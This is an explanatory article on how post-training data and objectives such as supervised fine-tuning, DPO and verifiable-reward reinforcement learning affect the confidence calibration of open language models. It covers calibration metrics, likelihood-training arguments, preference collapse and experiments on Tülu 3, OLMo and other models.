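# How post-training data affect the confidence calibration of open language models

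## What calibration is and how open models are post-trained

Calibration is how closely a language model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a model gives a thousand answers with 70% confidence and about 700 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 500 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is different from accuracy, because two models can each answer 70% of a test correctly while one reports confidence of around 70% and the other around 95%.

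Developers build a chat assistant by pretraining a base model on a very large body of text, then post-training it on much smaller sets of example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and often problems with checkable solutions. The post-training data differ a good deal between model families. When two families answer equally well but one is far more overconfident, these data are an obvious possible cause. Base models, training objectives and settings also differ, though, and most developers don't release their data.

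The question became prominent in 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented how calibration changed under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training in which the model learns to produce answers that people prefer. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recounts, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and RLHF damages their calibration even where it improves accuracy. OpenAI released neither GPT-4's weights nor its training data, so nobody outside the company could work out which part of the post-training caused the damage.

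### Measuring calibration

Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of *p*. Researchers therefore divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, usually ten, and group the answers into these bins, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of correct answers against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a large dip may reflect only a few answers.

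Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and get 42 right, and give 40 answers at 0.6 confidence and get 24 right. The first group has an accuracy of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2. The second has an accuracy of 0.6 and no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

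ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on where the bins fall, and a model can push it to zero by reporting its average accuracy on every question, which tells the user nothing about any particular answer. Researchers therefore often add two other measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

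$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the score reaches its minimum only when the reported probabilities match the true frequencies. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC measures only ranking, so adding the same amount to all of a model's confidences doesn't change it.

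The worked example shows how much the measures can differ. Each row below has the same 100 answers, 66 of them correct, and only the reported confidence changes.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 on the same 60, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 on all 100 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

Lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 fixes the calibration but leaves the ranking just as weak. The confidence scores in the last row have a perfect ECE but don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

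### Three readings of confidence

Computing each of these metrics requires a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Most benchmarks supply the judgment, and researchers obtain the confidence score in several ways.

One is to read it from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate. The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product over its tokens:

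$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Long answers have small products of token probabilities, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. On a multiple-choice test they can use the probability of the letter B, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the result depends on which tokens count as the answer. Free text is harder because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" mean the same thing and split the probability between them.

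To measure sampled confidence, which avoids that problem, researchers put the same question to the model many times and count how many of the answers agree in meaning. In *MetaFaith*, a study of how well models express their own uncertainty, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) generated 20 more answers for each response. A second model judged whether each of these answers supported a given claim. Support counted as 1, contradiction as 0 and an unclear case as one half, and the average was the confidence in the claim. They generated the answers by beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations instead of drawing at random, so their agreement figures are probably higher than random draws would give.

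The third reading is stated confidence, which is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 80% sure" or "probably". It is the only one of these readings that an ordinary user sees. It is also sensitive to how the researcher phrases the request.

The three can disagree. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.55 on option B, gives B's content in 14 of 20 free answers, and replies "95%" when a user asks how sure it is. If 70% of such answers are right, the model is underconfident by its token probabilities, well calibrated by sampling and badly overconfident in what it states. The stated figure is generated text, and it depends on which expressions of certainty the training answers contained and where they occurred. A claim that some dataset "harms calibration" therefore means little unless we know which of the three was measured. Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge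 also both make a model's answers vary, and the standard metrics do not separate these two causes of low confidence.

### Consistency and confidence fidelity

Consistency, which is easy to confuse with calibration, is how often a model gives the same answer when a user repeats or rewords a question. It doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia 20 times out of 20 is perfectly consistent and has a sampled confidence of 1, but it is wrong every time. Repeating a question in the same words measures much the same thing as sampled confidence. Rewording it is a harder test, because a model can give the same answer to identical prompts but change it when one phrase changes.

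Confidence fidelity is the agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Liu and colleagues call it faithful calibration, as distinct from the factual kind. They split a response *R* to a question *Q* into its separate claims $A_1,\dots,A_N$ and compute

$$F(Q,R)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

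where dec is how decisively the response words the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and conf is the share of repeated answers that support it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the decisiveness. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67 on short hedged answers and 0.68 on longer texts. That is good enough for averages over a thousand questions, and too loose to settle any single case.

Fidelity does not depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is probably Sydney", the judge scores the wording's decisiveness at 0.6, and 12 of 20 repeated answers also name Sydney. The answer is wrong, but its fidelity is 1 − |0.6 − 0.6| = 1. If a model instead writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with a decisiveness of 1, but names Canberra in only 8 of 20 repeats, the answer is right and its fidelity is 1 − |1 − 0.4| = 0.4. So if post-training makes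 a model's wording more decisive and its answers more consistent, fidelity can hold steady while calibration gets worse.

### From base model to assistant

A base model only predicts the next token of a text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. The stages that turn it into an assistant are easiest to follow in Tülu 3, a family of post-trained models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose paper, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), describes each stage and its data at length. The institute's OLMo 2 models went through the same three stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

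**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues next-token prediction on pairs of a prompt and an example response. A typical item in the Tülu 3 data is a mathematics problem that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote to suit an invented persona, along with its own step-by-step solution. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to end every solution with the words "I hope it is correct." The set contains nearly 150,000 such problems, so a model trained on it gets a lot of practice in expressing doubt regardless of a problem's difficulty.

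**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses preference data: a prompt *x*, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The older route is to train a reward model that scores answers, and then to use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO skips the reward model and maximizes, over all the pairs,

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

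where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength. The expression grows when the model raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises the rejected one's. Tülu 3 also divides each logarithm by the length of its answer, to counter a bias toward long replies. In one kind of item the prompt demands exactly three paragraphs. The chosen answer complies. To get the rejected one, GPT-4o first rewrites the prompt without the demand, and a reply to the loosened prompt serves as the bad example.

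Most Tülu 3 preference pairs come from a more general procedure. Four models drawn from a pool of 22 answer a prompt, and GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer becomes the rejected one. The honesty rubric gives 5 to a correct and confident answer, 4 to a correct but unconfident one, 3 to "I don't know", 2 to an unconfident wrong answer and 1 to a confident wrong one. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, confident wording scores 1 + 4*q* on average, hedged wording scores 2 + 2*q*, and declining to answer scores 3. Confident wording scores highest when *q* is above one half and declining scores highest when *q* is below it, so hedging never scores higher than both. This calculation is slightly simplified, because an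 answer that pinpoints its own possible mistakes can also score 5, and honesty makes up only a quarter of the final rating.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses a program, rather than human or model judgment, to score answers. For example, the model might be asked, "A shop sells 14 pens a day at 3 dollars each. How much does it take in a week?" The model writes out its reasoning, and the program extracts the last number. The reward is 10 if that number is 294 and 0 otherwise, whether the model writes "It is certainly 294" or "at a guess, 294." Training maximizes this reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

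With a weak penalty, the drift can be large. Lambert and colleagues give an example from a model trained on prompts with checkable constraints. They asked it for the length of a pen and told it to include two obscure words, and it replied with only those two words.

### What the open-data releases contain

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose weights anyone can download, and is almost fully open from post-training onward. The release includes the SFT, preference and RLVR data, the training and evaluation code, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The SFT set mixes real user conversations with synthetic mathematics and code, along with safety and multilingual material. It includes 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, some of which are incomplete or have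 answers that cannot be determined. The institute also released four variants of the 8-billion SFT model, each trained without one part of the data: the user conversations, the safety sets, the persona sets or the mathematics. Researchers can use these variants in a controlled experiment to measure how each part affects confidence, without having to train the models themselves.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, whose developers also released the pretraining data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 2 reuses almost all of the Tülu 3 post-training recipe. The SFT mix for its two middle sizes has 939,104 prompts, against Tülu 3's 939,344, and draws on the same subsets. Comparing Tülu 3 8B with OLMo 2 7B after SFT therefore changes the base model while keeping the data nearly the same. The comparison is imperfect because OLMo 2 7B needed a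 learning rate four times as high. For the 1B and 32B models, the developers later cleaned the mix, keeping a synthetic mathematics problem only when a majority of five attempted solutions agreed on the answer.

| Model | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409, mostly rated by GPT-4o | 29,946: mathematics, constraints |
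| OLMo 2 7B | 939,104 | about 366,700, rated by GPT-4o | mathematics, constraints |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 2,268,468 | 200,000, a strong model's answer over a weak one's | 104,869: mathematics, code, constraints, chat |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | about 2,152,000 | strong-over-weak pairs, plus pairs judged by a GPT model | 171,950: mathematics, code, constraints, chat |

OLMo 3 departs from this recipe in ways that matter for confidence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three lines of models built from one base. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. The Think line's SFT responses are long reasoning traces, mostly from the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT, so it inherits some of that training.

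The preference data changed more radically. The Think line uses no judge. Qwen3 32B, a capable reasoning model from Alibaba, writes the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than the quality of either. In a test on a development model, further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The pairs are built without a rubric for honesty, so any difference in how confidently the two models word their answers enters the training signal unchecked.

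Reinforcement learning in OLMo 3 also covers code and general chat. A program can run code against tests, but it cannot grade a chat reply, so a language model scores chat replies between 0 and 1. The chat rewards are therefore not verifiable, despite the name RLVR, and the phrasing of an answer can earn reward again.

In all of these releases, models from other developers generated a large share of the answers. Researchers can read every example that OLMo 3 was trained to imitate, but they cannot find out why QwQ-32B or GPT-4o answered as confidently as they did, because those models' training data are secret.

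Open-weight releases include much less. Walsh and colleagues describe such weights as only the final product of a long pipeline. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had publicly released post-training data. Some developers also withhold the base model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 32B, so outsiders cannot measure calibration before and after post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions, but it could follow the change stage by stage only in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open-data model trained with reinforcement learning before DPO instead of after it.

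Developers usually don't publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine major releases, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3, and found none. Outside researchers can measure calibration themselves, at least for the open-data models.

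## Why likelihood training tends to keep calibration and preference training does not

Base models tend to be well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains this as a by-product of likelihood training, in which a model learns to give high probability to the text in its training set. Pretraining and SFT are both forms of likelihood training. Preference training has a different objective, which pushes a model toward near-certainty.

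Their explanation concerns sampled confidence, which here is the share of repeated answers that fall into the largest group with the same meaning.

### The argument from loss

Likelihood training penalizes a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer in the data. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its favorite answer on a large set of questions, counting every phrasing of that answer, and the favorite is right only 60% of the time. There is an easy way to lower the loss: whenever confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every phrasing of the favorite by the same factor $e^{\tau}$, with τ slightly below zero, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. If *c* is the confidence and *a* the accuracy, the average loss changes by

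$$\Delta L(\tau)=\log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\bigr)-a\,\tau .$$

The slope at τ = 0 is *c* − *a*. A small adjustment in the right direction therefore lowers the loss unless confidence already equals accuracy, in which case no adjustment helps. In the example, the best adjustment brings the confidence down to exactly 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The gain is small, but a very simple rule achieves it, so a well-trained model should already have learned adjustments of this sort.

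But a language model writes one token at a time. Asked for the capital of France, it might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital", and it has to adjust the probabilities of these openings before it has named any city. The correct adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by $1-g+g\,e^{\tau}$ and rescales, where *g* is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up giving the favorite. The model therefore has to estimate, before each token, how likely it is to end up giving the favorite, but it doesn't need to know the correct answer. This is the argument's main condition, so likelihood training should produce calibration on questions where the model can predict its own answer before writing it.

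### How much of the argument has a proof

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of the kind above would lower its loss on those questions. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

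They assume that a trained base model has no easily learned improvement left. An earlier theorem lends this some support. Roughly, if small networks can express a family of adjustments, then fully minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves none of those adjustments worth making. Real training isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum, but the assumption is still fairly modest because it rules out only simple improvements, and the model need not be the best possible.

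The paper proves only part of the remaining step, from self-prediction to an easily learned adjustment. A small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and the running estimates of *g*, so a network could represent the adjustment. The proof does not establish that training would find it, and the paper calls its overall conclusion a heuristic.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

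Researchers can test the heuristic's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They sampled 50 answers to each question, using a prompt with five examples that set the answer style: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE.

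Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. More accurate base models did not have lower calibration error. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones combines the effects of every post-training stage. Mistral-7B has one version after SFT (Zephyr SFT) and a further version after DPO, so the stages can be compared separately. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. This result is the most relevant to the question of data because it places the damage at the preference stage. However, it covers only one lineage, and the DPO stage changed both the data and the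 objective, so we can't tell which of the two was responsible.

On the mathematics sets, even base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the most common answer is correct but has a confidence of only 0.6. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory explains the loss of calibration, since a model that needs several steps to find an answer can't predict that answer at the start, but it doesn't explain whether the model becomes underconfident or overconfident. It also doesn't imply that models such as OLMo 3 Think, which learn from long reasoning traces even at the SFT stage, will be calibrated.

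The researchers also tested the self-prediction condition directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The model was well calibrated in configurations where the add-on predicted this distribution well. Most of the configurations where it predicted badly used step-by-step reasoning. The correlation fits the theory, but it is based on 15 points from one model family and one dataset, and the reasoning runs account for much of it.

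### What the argument implies for fine-tuning data

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument also applies to SFT, but Nakkiran and colleagues state that the theory strictly requires the test questions to come from the training distribution. Base models largely meet this condition because their training text is so broad that most test sets resemble some part of it. The researchers would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people commonly get wrong. An SFT set is far narrower than a pretraining corpus, so training on it can harm calibration in at least three ways.

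One way SFT can cause overconfidence is through easy questions. Suppose the base model is 70% confident on an SFT set, but its top answer matches the example answer 95% of the time. Raising its confidence to 95% lowers the loss on this set. If the model makes the same change on unfamiliar questions, where 70% was accurate, it becomes overconfident by 25 points, and the SFT loss will not correct it. Training on a mix of both kinds of question should avoid this, provided the model can easily tell them apart. In that case the theorem extends to calibration on each kind separately.

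Post-training data can also affect a model's stated confidence through the wording of the example answers. The theorem holds for any grouping of answers, including one that sorts them into hedged and assured. For that grouping, it implies that likelihood training teaches a model how often the example answers hedge. If they never do, a model that never hedges predicts the data perfectly on this measure, and its stated confidence will be high whether or not it is right. This argument extends the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which does not cover stated confidence.

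The last is overfitting. Developers of base models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the held-out loss has started to rise, and Nakkiran and colleagues see this as the reason some classifiers are badly overconfident. An SFT run that makes many passes over a small dataset could make a language model overconfident in the same way.

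So likelihood training preserves calibration only for the kinds of inputs its data cover. The theory gives no such guarantee for preference training. The reason to expect overconfidence is the preference objective itself, since the lack of a guarantee alone doesn't predict it.

### How preference training sharpens a model

RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr),$$

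where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from the reference model it started as. A larger β holds it closer. The solution takes one step. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since *Z* doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, the best model is π* itself. Dividing its probabilities for two answers gives

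$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training multiplies the reference odds by the exponential of the reward gap over β. DPO has the same optimum.

The reward gap comes from the preference data. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ is $p=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, so the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If raters split 70–30, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives an exponent of about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 4,800. A model that began with even odds then picks that answer 99.98% of the time. A model that began at 99 to 1 against it would still pick it 98% of the time.

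*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the resulting probability of the majority's answer when the reference model starts with even odds.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
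| 70–30 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same result for training with no KL penalty, describing a deterministic model that ignores minority preferences. This is usually called preference collapse, a term from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

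With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model's odds were even. If the raters and the reference model both favored the same answer 70–30, training multiplies the two sets of odds, and the trained model favors that answer about 84% of the time. Xiao and colleagues found that even odds are rare in practice. For pairs of answers drawn from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's preference between the two was often close to 0 or 1, which they suspect is partly due to differences in length. A reference preference that strong can outweigh the raters' preferences even at β = 1.

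Most preference datasets, however, contain one label per pair rather than a 70–30 split, so *p* is treated as 1 and the ideal reward gap is infinite. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the odds grow, and β only sets how quickly the gradient shrinks. With β = 0.1, the odds have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰ before the preference probability implied by the loss reaches 99%. In practice, the length of training, the learning rate and the resemblance between pairs limit this growth. If 30% of similar pairs carry the opposite label and the model can't memorize each one, the conflicting labels pull the reward gap back toward 0.85. Disagreement in the data therefore limits confidence, and a dataset labeled by one consistent judge contains less disagreement. A single label also doesn't record how much better the preferred response was. In Tülu 3's data, a pair rated 4.25 and 4 gets the same label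 as a pair rated 5 and 1.

Tülu 3's version of DPO divides each logarithm by the answer's length, which complicates comparisons of β. If two answers each have *T* tokens, the odds between them are multiplied by exp(*T* × gap/β), so a β that looks large can still sharpen the model a great deal.

DPO's loss is also a log-loss, but it predicts the rater's choice, so DPO is in a sense well calibrated about the wrong thing. In the 70–30 example, its implied prediction is σ(0.1 × ln 4,800) ≈ 0.70, which is correct. To produce that figure, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to reach 4,800 to 1.

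### From preferred answers to factual confidence

A 70–30 split among raters doesn't mean the majority has a 70% chance of being right. The same rate of rater error can leave a model well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on how the errors are distributed across questions. Suppose that 70% of the labels in each of two preference datasets favor the correct answer. In the first, raters make random slips, so the correct answer wins 70–30 on every question. A model that collapses onto the majority answer is then almost certain and almost always right. In the second, raters reliably pick the correct answer on 70% of questions and a better-written wrong answer on the rest. The collapsed model is just as certain but right only 70% of the time, so its ECE is close to 0.3.

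Slocum and colleagues make the related point that when much of the disagreement between raters is random error, giving the majority preference more weight than its share of the ratings reduces the noise, as a majority vote would. This is probably the case in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, connect collapse to factual questions. They argue that a model trained to favor one answer in each preference pair does the same on new pairs, and then on multiple-choice tests, where it concentrates its probability on one of the letters A to D whether or not that letter is right. They offer this as an observation and don't prove it. The formula for the optimum doesn't imply it either, because it applies to each prompt separately. If the reward doesn't distinguish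 between "A" and "B" on some question, the odds between them should stay as they were, so overconfidence on such questions must come from the way the network generalizes.

The paper's evidence is that four post-trained models were overconfident, including the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, which had an ECE of 0.195. Another of the four, Vicuna-7B, had an ECE of 0.142 but fits the explanation badly. The main text describes it as a product of RLHF, while the appendix describes only SFT on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If the appendix is right, SFT on conversations alone can leave a model this miscalibrated on exam questions, which is consistent with the limits of the likelihood argument. The paper gives no ECE for Vicuna's base model, so some of the error may have been there before fine-tuning.

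A more direct test comes from Slocum and colleagues, who held the preference data fixed and varied how strongly the objective sharpens the model. The KL penalty does two jobs: it keeps the model near the reference, and it rewards spread-out probabilities. They gave the second job its own weight, α. The optimum for a pair becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha},$$

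which is ordinary DPO when α = β and grows flatter as α rises. They started from a Mistral-7B model after SFT and followed the Zephyr preference recipe. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and on TruthfulQA, the DPO setting was worse calibrated than the SFT model. Raising α soon brought the calibration error below the SFT model's, at similar accuracy.

This is good evidence that the sharpness of the preference objective affects factual confidence, at least in token probabilities, but weaker evidence that collapse on the preference pairs was the cause. In theory, raising α is equivalent to raising every whole-answer probability of the DPO model to the power β/α and rescaling. That flattening would help an overconfident model, whatever made it overconfident. The link between preferred answers and factual confidence is therefore well observed and plausibly explained, but nobody in this line of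 work has proved it.

### When calibration can be restored

Xiao and colleagues also ask whether a preference-trained model must give up accuracy to become calibrated again. They define a target model as the most accurate model with zero ECE. A model less accurate than the target is in the "calibratable" regime, where it could in principle reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model more accurate than the target is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where its ECE must be above zero by the definition of the target.

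To measure the error, they take the average gap between a model's option probabilities and the target's. This gap is an upper bound on classwise ECE, a variant of ECE that measures the calibration of every option's probability, not just the highest. They prove that at any accuracy there is a model whose gap is at most twice the difference between its accuracy and the target's. A badly trained model with the same accuracy can have a gap well above this bound.

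In their experiments, fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the loss applied only to the correct letter, cut the four models' ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. Accuracy rose slightly, so they place preference-trained models in the calibratable regime. ECE also fell on ARC-Challenge, a science test left out of the fine-tuning, from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07. Most of this is expected under the likelihood argument, since the fine-tuning is likelihood training on questions much like the test. Temperature scaling, a simpler remedy that flattens all the probabilities by one fitted amount, removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error on the main test. Evidently, much of the excess confidence was a general sharpening of the probabilities.

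Applying the loss to the question text as well raised accuracy on the main test to between 83% and 91%, while ECE stayed at about 0.09 to 0.12. A penalty on calibration error could lower ECE, but a strong penalty cut accuracy to below 50%. The paper treats this as the non-calibratable regime.

The boundary between the regimes is hard to locate, and the paper leaves the accuracy threshold for any given network as an open problem. The trade-off in these experiments may reflect what this kind of fine-tuning can learn from 3,000 questions, rather than a limit on accuracy itself. Any model can keep its chosen answers, and hence its accuracy, while lowering its confidence in them to match how often they are right. If the network can represent that change, it can reach zero ECE on the chosen answers at any accuracy above chance.

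## Experiments that change the supervised data

According to the likelihood argument, SFT data can damage calibration through easy questions, the wording of the example answers, and overfitting. To test this, researchers need to train the same starting model on different example answers and keep everything else the same. Few studies fully do this, and in most the datasets differ in several ways at once or the learning rate changes along with the data.

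### Synthetic and crowd-written examples

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues compared two instruction datasets by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, one of Meta's first open-weight models, on each. OpenAI's GPT-3 generated the first, Alpaca, by expanding 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 instructions with responses. Thousands of volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant, which supplied about 11,000 single-turn exchanges in English. The researchers sampled the same number of examples from each dataset and trained on each sample for three epochs (passes through the data).

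The study measured token-probability confidence on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. The OpenAssistant model was better calibrated, and after one epoch its calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's, but it worsened quickly in the later epochs. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so calibration worsened mostly because confidence rose.

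The same study also trained models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The LoRA models had lower ECE than the fully fine-tuned ones on all three tasks, and further epochs often changed it by only about 0.001. On MMLU, Alpaca with LoRA behaved much like OpenAssistant with full fine-tuning, so the training method could offset the choice of dataset. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either, because the LoRA runs used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the full fine-tuning runs used 2 × 10⁻⁵.

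Three further epochs of RLHF on the Alpaca model did not significantly worsen its calibration. That stage also used LoRA and started from an already miscalibrated model, so the result provides little evidence about how preference training affects a well-calibrated one.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that OpenAssistant did less harm to calibration because it is more diverse. Many Alpaca items descend from the same seed task and share its format and content. When they embedded the responses with a sentence-embedding model and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, the Alpaca responses formed dense clumps, while the OpenAssistant responses were spread more evenly. They also note that longer pretraining on a huge, varied corpus improved calibration, while longer training on a small instruction set made it worse. They describe the diversity explanation as "mostly based on intuition".

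A t-SNE plot can't establish that diversity explains the ECE results. The method is designed to keep nearest neighbors together, which distorts larger distances and tends to even out differences in density. How clustered the points look also depends on a setting for roughly how many neighbors each point should have. Measuring distances between the original vectors would avoid these problems but wouldn't identify the cause, because the two datasets also differ in who wrote them, in tone, and probably in length, correctness and how often the answers hedge. With only two datasets, each of these differences fits the ECE results equally well. A real test would vary diversity within one source, for example by comparing 10,000 Alpaca examples descended from 20 seed tasks with 10,000 descended from all 175.

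### Newer datasets and label smoothing

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on the Tülu 3 mixture, which is part of that family's recipe, and on OpenHermes, another instruction set. They then tested the models on exam questions translated into dozens of languages. They kept batch size, optimizer and warm-up the same throughout but searched for a learning rate over a twentyfold range, so the learning rate may also differ between runs.

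The table gives ECE on GlobalMMLU, a four-option test in 42 languages.

| Base model | Before tuning | OpenHermes | Tülu 3 mixture | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tülu 3 mixture, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
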